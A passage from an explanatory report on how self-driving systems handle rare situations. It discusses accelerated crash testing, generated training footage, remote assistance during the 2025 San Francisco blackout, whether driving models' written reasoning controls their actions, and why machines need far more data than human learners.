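where μ is the true crash rate. The variance explodes when q(x) is much smaller than P(x) for some kind of crash. Imagine that there is a second kind of crash, also with a real probability of one in a million, that the engineers have not thought of. Their changes to the traffic happen to reduce its probability in the test to one in a billion, which gives it a weight of 1,000. In a million test drives there is only about a one in a thousand chance that it will occur at all. If it does not, the engineers will report about half the true crash rate. If it occurs once, the estimate will be about 500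 times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a company runs the test once. It will probably see only crashes with small weights, and nothing in the results will reveal that half the danger is missing.

A drive's weight is also the product of the weights of its manoeuvres. If a simulator makes each of 20 manoeuvres either twice or half as likely as in real traffic, the drive's weight can range from about a millionth to about a million. Tests of long drives therefore have to change the traffic sparingly.

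### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), built a test of this kind at the University of Michigan. They modelled normal traffic from driving data. The simulated vehicles around the car being tested mostly follow that model, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of each such move, and the researchers weight every resulting crash as above.

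The network had to learn which moves would make the estimate most precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore scored each moment by roughly how likely a crash was within the next second or so, removed those where a crash was unlikely, and joined the rest. In a simpler experiment, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

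Estimating a car's crash rate to within 30 per cent on a simulated two-lane highway took 190 million tests in normal simulated traffic and about 91,000 in the trained traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer. Each test covered 400 metres, so the total distances were about 47 million miles and 23,000 miles. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, so the average crash had a weight of about 0.00005 in the estimate. The method also worked with a car model that the network had not trained on, and with a real car on test tracks surrounded by virtual traffic. Feng and colleagues claim speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times across their experiments.

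The baseline for that claim is testing in simulated normal traffic, and the estimate is unbiased only relative to that simulation. The test won't include vehicles towed backwards, for example, unless the traffic model does. An accelerated test can also mislead. One variant of the method produced more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress, but its final estimate of the crash rate was too low. This can happen if a test concentrates on the kinds of crashes it already produces easily and neglects others.

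Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* puts the saving at a factor of one thousand in its headline and at 99.99 per cent, a factor of 10,000, in its text. Both figures are within the range Feng and colleagues give. The experiments measured how quickly engineers can test a finished car, so neither figure means that a driving system needs a thousand times less training data. Feng and colleagues left training on the simulated events to later work.

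### Training on near misses

The Michigan group took up that question in a 2026 study in Nature Communications. Liu and Feng had already argued that a controller needs near misses as well as crashes to learn how to avoid a crash. Near misses are also easier to collect. Liu says they occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing.

According to Michigan Engineering, training on crashes and near misses together improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 per cent in tests at Mcity. *Self-driving cars*, a shorter summary from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, one of the study's funders, gives the same figure. Neither account defines safety performance or states the baseline. The baseline could be the car before the extra training or a car trained on crashes alone, and only the second would show how much the near misses contributed. If safety performance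 means the crash rate, a 90 per cent improvement means one-tenth as many crashes as the baseline.

To collect near misses automatically, engineers need a measure of how close a car came to crashing. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) lists two common ones. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

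Both measures require two road users on conflicting paths, so they miss dangers without an immediate conflict. A car that drives past a stopped school bus when no child is crossing doesn't produce a low time to collision, and neither does a car that drives into floodwater. Engineers have to write a separate rule to find these cases or wait for a person to notice them.

### Generated driving footage

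A traffic simulator that moves vehicles around a map can test planning, but a system that drives from cameras also needs images. Some simulators rebuild a recorded street in 3D and render it from the simulated car's position. Cheng and colleagues note that the rendered images deteriorate at viewpoints the original cameras did not cover. A world model can generate these missing views, or a scene that nobody filmed.

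*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model to add missing camera views to real recordings of rare events. Dashcams film many such events, but only from the front, whereas Alpamayo R1, the NVIDIA driving model to be trained, takes four camera views. The system estimates the car's movement from the front video, projects what the front camera filmed into the side cameras' views and has the video model fill in the rest. The resulting training data shows a real event with partly invented surroundings.

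They tested the resulting data by training Alpamayo R1 further on different mixtures and running the model in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator built from real drives. The test scenes contained complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks.

| Further training | Average driving score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
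| Random clips and rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |

The random clips alone account for 85 per cent of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The rare clips added 0.048 with real side views and 0.032 with generated ones. The comparison had no model trained on the same number of extra random clips instead, so some of this gain may come from having more data of any kind. The fall in the collision rate from 11.1 per cent to zero may reflect a difference of only two scenes, because the percentages fit a total of about 18 scenes, although the paper describes 53 events.

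The generated views did nearly as well as real ones even though they were inaccurate. On unfamiliar scenes, the typical pixel in the generated side views was off by 20–25% of the full brightness range. The driving model may have needed only rough information about what was beside the vehicle in these scenes. That would not be enough if the danger came from the side. If a cyclist never appeared in the front camera, the video model has no information from which to reconstruct that cyclist.

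Adding rare clips from Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, also with generated side views, raised the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. The average stayed the same. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch in content, as NVIDIA's rare clips included 62 of police officers or workers directing traffic and Waymo's included none. The evidence is weak because there were only about eight intersection scenes, but it suggests engineers should check what a source of rare events contains before adding it.

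Cheng and colleagues generated the rare object itself. Their model takes a map, the car's path, a box for each road user, and a text description and picture of what should fill the box. It produces matching footage for several cameras and a lidar. To teach it about trucks carrying trees, they trained it for a few hundred more steps, with half the examples from the handful of real clips of such trucks and half from ordinary driving. They changed only a small set of added weights so the model would keep its general abilities.

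They then generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks and added them to the detector's 50,000 real clips. The detector had found one of the 99 labelled examples (1.0 per cent) before the addition and found 69 (69.7 per cent) after it, while its accuracy on ordinary objects hardly changed. This is the clearest evidence here that generated data can fix a specific weakness. However, the result covers only detection, and a car that detects the truck could still follow it too closely.

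The team also did not train a detector that saw the few real clips more often, so the result does not show how much the generator helped beyond oversampling. Because the team had so few clips, the 99 test examples may come from only a few trucks. If any of the clips used to adapt the generator also appeared in the test, the result would look better than it should.

Errors in generated clips can become errors in the labels. Cheng and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether the objects in footage matched their descriptions. It reported a match 59.1 per cent of the time for generated footage and 75.4 per cent for real footage. If engineers ask for a truck covered in branches and get an ordinary truck, the clip adds nothing about the rare case. A mismatched clip can also train a system to take the wrong action, for example when engineers ask for a police officer waving traffic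 through and the officer in the clip is holding it back.

### What a generator can add

Simulated and generated data can contain only what the generator learned from its own data or what its designers put in. This is the main objection to using such data, but it rules out less than it seems to.

The generator can be trained on much broader data than the fleet collects. Liu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both started from Wan 2.1, a general video model. Waymo built the world model it announced in February 2026 on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and demonstrated it with scenes such as a tornado and an elephant on the road. A driving company can therefore draw on a general model's knowledge of how things look, including things its own cars never recorded. The demonstrations do not show whether a generated elephant reacts to an approaching car as a real one would,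 and a car trained in the simulation will learn from the elephant's behaviour even if it is unrealistic.

Generators are also good at recombining what they can draw. Once the Meituan model could draw a truck carrying trees, the team could put the truck in different streets, weather and positions. They also changed a bus into a cement mixer in a single image, and the model continued the scene with the cement mixer in it. No fleet will record every such combination, but generated footage can supply many of them. The footage is useful only if the designers know or can compute the right response to each combination.

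Simulation can also reveal consequences that nobody explicitly programmed. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, and it worked out strategies by playing. Similarly, Feng and colleagues specified how vehicles can move, and the network found sequences of ordinary manoeuvres that led to a crash. A simulated car can also drift out of its lane and practise getting back, which, without endangering anyone, produces the kind of recovery data that DAgger collects. These discoveries are reliable only to the extent that the simulator's rules match the real world.

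A new kind of event breaks a rule that the generator has learned or the designers have assumed. Before the collisions in Phoenix, an engineer could have asked a generator for footage of a tow truck pulling a pickup. A generator trained on ordinary traffic would probably have shown the pickup directly behind the truck, because towed vehicles nearly always follow that way. Adding that footage to the training data would have strengthened the expectation that proved wrong in Phoenix. An engineer who knew that a pickup can be towed backwards at an angle could have requested that instead, but it would then have been a known kind of event.

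The first example of an unknown kind of event has to come from a crash, a near miss, a customer taking over control or an engineer's imagination. A generator can then turn a few examples into hundreds of varied ones, so a learner needs fewer real examples of each kind. In the model of Zou and colleagues, this saves data but doesn't change the exponent.

How much generated data can help a whole fleet depends on what share of unfamiliar situations are new combinations of familiar things rather than new kinds of things. If a car meets an unfamiliar situation every 1,000 miles and nine in ten are new combinations, a perfect generator would extend the interval to 10,000 miles, and more generated footage would not extend it further. Nobody has measured this share for driving. Researchers could get closer to measuring it by withholding a whole kind of event from both the generator and the people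 who write its instructions, then testing the driving model on that kind of event. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues did this, because both began with real footage of the events they wanted their models to handle better.

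## Acting safely in situations the training data lacked

No matter how much data a company collects or generates, its cars will meet situations that the data does not cover. The company can keep the cars away from some of these situations. In the others, a car can respond cautiously, ask a person, or work out what to do from rules and general knowledge.

### Restricting where and when a car drives

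Restricting the operational design domain shortens the tail that a system has to learn. Take the earlier example of a scene with 10 factors, each with five possible values, the most common of which occurs 90 per cent of the time. If a company drives only when three of the factors, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, have their usual values, the number of possible combinations falls from 9.8 million to 78,125. Scenes with three or more unusual values fall from 7 per cent of driving to 2.6 per cent. The company gives up 27 per cent of the driving it could have done.

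This reduces the data requirement, but people cannot use the service when it snows. It also works only for conditions that the company can foresee and check. A dispatcher can check the weather forecast or exclude freeways, but cannot predict where a car will encounter a badly towed pickup. Conditions may also change during a trip, so a car needs a safe way to stop driving when its street is no longer within its domain.

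A company's safety record is hard to interpret without knowing what its domain excludes. California's motor vehicle department publishes a description of each company's domain. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) cited this when it opposed extending the commission's own disclosure rule to pilot services and later domain changes.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

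A detector for unfamiliar input scores each scene by how much it differs from the training data. It might measure how far the network's internal representation of the scene is from those of the training examples, or how much several separately trained networks disagree about what to do. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car slows down, stops or asks for help.

A detector with a lower threshold catches more unfamiliar situations but raises more false alarms. Suppose a company's fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets a dangerous unfamiliar situation once every 100,000 miles, or 40 times a week. At one threshold, the detector catches 36 of them and raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles, or 4,000 a week. At a lower threshold, it catches 38 but raises a false alarm every 100 miles, or 40,000 a week. The company would accept 36,000 extra false alarms to catch two more dangerous situations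 if each alarm made the car slow slightly, but probably not if each one stopped it in traffic.

Such a detector finds gaps in coverage, which are only one source of mistakes. In the study of city walking, most of the model's worst errors happened in fairly ordinary scenes. A detector might also fail to flag a stop sign held by a worker, because people, poles and signs all appear in the training data.

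Stopping is the usual fallback, but it's not always safe. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over is better, but the car must find a gap and a clear place to stop in a scene it may have misunderstood. A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases before August 2023 in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic, and emergency responders warned of delays to police and fire crews.

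### Advice from remote staff

When a self-driving car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a person who sees what the car's cameras see. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific requests, and the software can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. The cars drove more than four million miles a week.

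The staffing puts only a loose upper limit on how often the cars ask for help. If every request took one minute and the staff worked without pause, they could answer one request for every 5.7 miles driven, but the real rate could be a hundred times lower. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

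Remote advice is too slow for emergencies. Waymo reports typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels almost 7 metres in the time a signal takes to go abroad and back, not counting the time staff need to respond. Remote staff can therefore help only when the car can wait. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that loses contact with them will usually pull over.

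People also give wrong answers. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Every company in the inquiry said its software would ignore dangerous advice. This is hard to guarantee, because a car that needs help deciding whether to proceed has little basis for judging the answer.

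Remote assistance relies on human labour to handle situations the training data lacked. If the number of requests per mile stays the same, a fleet ten times larger needs about ten times as many staff. Each request records a situation the software could not resolve and the advice a person gave. These records can be used as training data, so the need for staff may fall over time.

### The San Francisco blackout

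On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

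According to Waymo's filing, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo says that over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

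The remaining stops caused serious problems. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reported that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

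A remote team can serve a large fleet cheaply because cars normally need help at different times. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute, about 13 people are busy on average. If all 800 ask at once, a team of 70 takes more than 11 minutes to answer them all. Delays can then create more requests, since stationary cars block junctions and confuse nearby traffic. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company handles each car separately.

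The total number of crossings does not explain the overload. One-minute checks for all 7,000, spread evenly over 11 hours, would have kept about 11 people busy. Waymo blames a spike in requests. Each check may also have taken much longer than a minute in heavy traffic, but Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell.

The software already had a rule for a dark traffic light, but Waymo had not prepared for hundreds of cars applying that rule in the same part of the city for hours. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. That should help in the next blackout, but a flood or an earthquake could disrupt many cars at once in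 a different way.

### Rules and named scenarios

A rule can cover cases that the data lacks. If engineers program a car never to pass a school bus with its stop arm out, the car doesn't need a recorded example from every street where a bus might stop. Waymo applies this principle in a separate program that checks planned paths against traffic laws and physical limits. But the car still needs examples to recognise the stop arm. Rules also have exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. And a program that rejects a path still has to find a better one.

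Mobileye uses explicit structure during training. In their essay on the long tail, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that ordinary training minimises average error, so a system can fail every time it meets a motorcyclist lying in the road and its average will hardly change. They propose to minimise the error on the worst type of scenario instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_s\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

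Here θ is the model's weights and s is a scenario that someone can describe in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". G(s) produces variations of that scenario, each with an input x and a correct output y, and ℓ is the model's error on one variation. Averaging over the variations prevents a single mislabelled clip from dominating.

Mobileye's Meteor agent, a program built around a vision-language model, looks for the type of scenario that a driving model handles worst. It examines a failure, proposes a cause in words and searches millions of hours of recordings for similar cases. If the driving model does much worse on these cases than on average, Meteor adds them to the training data, along with generated scenes if there are too few real ones.

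The method should reduce the miles a company has to collect, because it concentrates training on known weaknesses. The work shifts to finding those weaknesses, and the maximum error is taken only over the scenarios that Meteor lists. A scenario can also have a high error because several actions are acceptable and the recording shows just one. More training on that scenario would not make the car safer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not report a measured drop in failures, and Meteor does not help a car that meets an unlisted scenario today.

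### Models that reason before acting

Some vision-language-action models write a short explanation before they choose a path. The explanation is meant to connect a rare scene to a familiar action. For example, a model that writes "a worker is holding the stop sign, so wait until it turns" may need few recordings of such workers, because it can draw on what its language model learned from text and images.

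In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a language model receives the camera images and writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. A second network uses this text and the images to produce a path for the next six seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's engineers used both software and people to label 700,000 video segments with causes and decisions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations, safe paths, and agreement between the explanation and the path.

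Researchers compared a driving model that outputs paths with explanations to a version trained on the same data to output only paths. They tested both in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each.

| Result | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the drivable area | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Distance between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
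| Distance, leaving out encounters that were not the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |
| Computing time per decision | 29 ms | 99 ms |

The first row is fairly good evidence of an improvement, although the difference is only four or five scenarios. NVIDIA presents the second row as a 25 per cent reduction, but the difference is less than one scenario out of 75 and could easily be chance. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car. In open-loop tests, reasoning reduced the error by 12 per cent on difficult scenes and about 5 per cent on ordinary ones, which fits the idea that it helps most in the tail. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

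Other closed-loop tests had similar results. *CoT4AD* (2025) describes a model that identifies objects, answers questions about the scene and predicts what will happen next. The model completed 55 per cent of its simulated drives with all three abilities and 45 per cent with prediction alone. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that training on more detailed labels for reasons and actions improved results on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests.

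These comparisons vary the model's training data, so they do not show that the explanation itself guides the car. Writing explanations during training may just train the network to detect relevant features, much as step-by-step labels helped the robot that sorted toy donuts. To test whether the explanation guides the car, researchers have to change it while the model is running.

### Whether the explanation controls the car

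Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They changed the decision in a model's explanation, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and compared how far the planned path moved with how far it moved after a harmless rewording. For scale, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, changing the decision moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the average was about 3 per cent, and deleting the explanation or replacing it with dots had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

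They also checked whether the unedited path matched the direction given in the explanation. Alpamayo-1.5's path did in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The test may be too harsh because it was based only on which side the path ended on. A car that moves left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up to the right. AutoVLA's path agreed with its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing the explanation barely affected the path. The two probably agree because both depend on the same images and instructions.

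*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that written explanations had no measurable influence on Alpamayo-1.5's path, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. Researchers inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the path stayed nearly the same as long as the model had either its camera images or the record of the car's recent motion. In both studies, visual input mattered far more than the model's written explanations.

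The KITScenes study of rare driving scenes, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found that most reasoning models planned better than models without reasoning. Alpamayo 2 had an average error of 2.5 metres, compared with 10 metres for the best model without reasoning. But the models also differed in design and training, and one reasoning model, AutoVLA, had the largest error of all. Removing the reasoning from a model sometimes worsened its planning and sometimes improved it.

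Alpamayo 2 carried out all its stated actions in only 14 per cent of scenes. When the stated and executed actions disagreed, the stated ones usually scored higher, so the model often seems to state the right action without carrying it out. Training can narrow this gap. In NVIDIA's experiments, rewarding only good explanations lowered the score for agreement between explanation and path from 0.62 to 0.53, but rewarding agreement as well raised it to 0.85.

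Reasoning has not removed the need for driving examples either. In closed-loop tests by Liu and colleagues, extra training on randomly chosen clips prevented most of Alpamayo R1's collisions in rare scenes, although some of the improvement may have come from adapting to the simulator. The newer Alpamayo 1.5, tested without that training, collided in 61.1 per cent of scenes, about as often as R1 did before the extra training.

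## Why people seem to need far less data

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which include hardly any of the rare situations that driving companies collect. If a machine could learn this way, its developer would need far less data on the long tail. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a 2026 essay about this gap between people and machines, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data. He doubts that systems have become much better at learning from each example.

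Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a millionfold difference. His total for people is about right, since 16 waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. But 10 trillion tokens is only 50,000 times 200 million, and a millionfold difference would require 200 trillion. Converting the human total to tokens, at about 1.3 tokens per word, reduces each ratio by about a quarter.

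The assumed rate of listening makes little difference. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, deliberately overestimates it at 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which gives 105 million words by the age of four. At that rate a person would hear about 470 million words by 18, and 10 trillion tokens is still about 20,000 times that number.

The driving comparison depends much more on what one counts. Patel says Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience. To check this, the table uses the largest training set in Waymo's scaling study and Tesla's 10 billion miles, converted to hours at 30 miles an hour.

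| Human experience counted | Waymo's study (447,000 hours) | Tesla's fleet (about 333 million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 22,000 times as much | 17 million times as much |
| 16 years of waking life (93,000 hours) | 5 times as much | 3,600 times as much |

Patel's figure fits Tesla if every mile counts as training data, but it doesn't fit Waymo's study. The models in that study did not have to learn to see, and Waymo also trains its cars in simulation. The standard of driving differs too, since new drivers crash more often than experienced ones, whereas Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver. The table therefore does not show how much data a machine would need to drive only as well as a newly licensed teenager.

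### What people know before they start

Defenders of current methods reply that the comparison is unfair because the teenager has been learning about the world for 16 years, while many networks start from nothing. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. For example, the robot that Lin and colleagues taught to pour water could barely do it without a pretrained vision network.

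In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much people depend on prior knowledge. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they made versions that looked different, to hide particular clues. All but one kept the same rules and layout. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

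| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need a new sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
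| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues are hidden | 20 minutes |

Without the visual clues, people took 11 times as long and explored almost at random. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many players gave up even after Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, or 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Hiding the clues therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. But the players still knew that things fall, that the arrow keys move the character and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves,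 despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. They did not measure how new players would do, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the advantage would remain if people lost all their relevant knowledge.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and scored almost four times as much. People may handle most rare situations well because their expectations usually hold, but do badly when an expectation is wrong.

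Networks also learn faster once they have broad knowledge. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and networks, argues that networks learn roughly as efficiently as people or animals when the comparison is fair. Its examples include a language model learning an unfamiliar language from a book, and a comparison of a network's vision with that of chicks raised in virtual reality. These cases are suggestive, but the essay gives no figures for them.

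*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, written in August 2025, doubts that language models learn new ideas from a few examples in their input. The examples may only prompt the model to reproduce something from its training. The essay cites the models' trouble with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. That evidence is out of date, because the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. The doubt itself is harder to dismiss, since developers can train models on many similar puzzles beforehand.

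### Evolution and the senses

Some of what people know may come from evolution, but the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion letters need only two bits each, so it is actually about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Patel thinks that evolution supplied the brain's learning methods and objectives, and that people learn the equivalent of a model's weights during their lives.

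A small genome can still contain useful assumptions. *35 Thoughts About AGI* estimates that evolution has optimised hundreds of millions of decisions in the design of the brain. The program that Dubey and colleagues tested shows how compact an assumption can be. Most of the disguises made little difference to its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image. A few lines of code had given the program a bias that people also have. Such a bias is both prior knowledge and part of the learning algorithm, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap between people and machines comes from each.

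Another reply is that people receive far more data than their word count suggests, because they also see, hear and touch. By one physiological estimate, an eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 18 years of waking life. By this measure people receive more data than language models do, since 100 trillion tokens stored at 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits.

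But much of what the eye sends is repetitive. Someone who looks at the same room for an hour learns little from most of those bits, which is why *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* calls the raw rate meaningless. Patel's estimate for all the senses is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If a person receives 100 billion, models still train on 100 to 1,000 times as much.

Most sensory data is visual, so people born blind provide a natural test. They lack skills that depend on sight, but Patel points out that their general intelligence is the same as everyone else's. He argues that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading probably also take in far fewer than 200 million words, but are also fully intelligent. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives a more qualified account, in which blind and deaf people do much worse on language tasks but often have a normal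 ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

This is good evidence that general reasoning doesn't require most of the sensory stream. It is weaker evidence about driving, which depends on judging distance and motion by sight. A teenager's years of seeing could be essential for that skill even if they contribute little to general intelligence.

### Whether a better learning algorithm is missing

Some of the gap may exist because developers have chosen cheap methods over data-efficient ones. In model-based learning, a program learns to predict what its actions will do, then uses those predictions to practise or plan. EfficientZero V2, one such program, did better than people on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It still did much worse than people on some games where rewards were rare and the player had to explore. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the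 game Minecraft from recordings alone, and outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data.

The lack of a world model can't fully explain why self-driving systems need so much data, since Waymo and Tesla already train their software in learned simulators. Model size may matter more for these systems. A car's onboard computer can hold only a network that is tiny compared with a brain, and small networks generally need more data than large ones to reach the same error.

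All these explanations face a strong objection. If prior experience accounted for the gap, engineers could give an existing algorithm the equivalent of a childhood through virtual worlds, videos and books, then about 30 hours of driving, and it should drive as well as a person. No company has shown such a system, although it would be much easier to build than what Waymo and Tesla have built. The limits of a car's computer do not explain this, because a company could run the demonstration in a data centre. Perhaps nobody has used enough computing power in the attempt, but the absence of any such system still suggests that current algorithms lack something people have.

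Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how much more algorithms could learn from text when computing power is unlimited. They trained language models on 200 million tokens, which happens to be close to Patel's estimate for a human childhood. With the usual methods, making the model larger or repeating the data too often eventually made it worse, because it fitted the quirks of its training text. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and then averaged the predictions of several models.

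Kim and colleagues estimate that their best method could match the usual one with 5.17 times less data. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, used data 3.75 times as efficiently as the usual method. In a separate test on mathematics, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outperformed one trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion.

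These are large gains from simple changes, but they are small compared with a 50,000-fold gap. The extrapolated error after 200 million tokens was 3.17, whereas the fitted curves level off at about 1.9 with unlimited data. The improvement also looked like a constant factor at every amount of data tested, so it would reduce the amount of data needed to cover the tail without changing how quickly that amount rises.

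### How much data an unlimited model would save

Patel uses the Chinchilla equation to argue that even a model with infinitely many parameters would still need about a tenth as much data as a current one. The brain's size might therefore explain only part of why people learn from less data, even though Patel puts the brain at roughly 100 trillion synapses and a leading model at about 5 trillion parameters.

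The equation adds an error due to limited size (N parameters) and one due to limited data (D tokens) to a constant:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}},\qquad a=0.34,\quad b=0.28$$

The cost of training is roughly proportional to N times D. A developer can therefore make the model 1 per cent larger and use 1 per cent less data for about the same cost. At the best allocation, a small swap of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

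$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}}=\frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

The error due to limited size is then b/a, or 0.82, times the error due to limited data. An infinitely large model has no error due to size, so its error due to data can be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. If D′ is the amount of data it needs,

$$\frac{D}{D'}=\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}=(1.82)^{1/0.28}\approx 8.5$$

A and B cancel out, so the answer is the same at any scale. The more precise exponents in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the original fit, also give 8.5, and the equal exponents in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* give 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is therefore about right. A model 20 times larger, which would match his figure for the brain, needs 4.5 times less data, which is already more than half of the benefit.

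The calculation assumes that the developer divided the budget optimally. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, developers often train small models on far more data than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the same equation implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement by a factor of about 58. For one with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, the factor is only 3.3. If a similar law holds for driving, the small size of the networks in cars could be increasing their data requirement by much more than the figure of 8.5 suggests.

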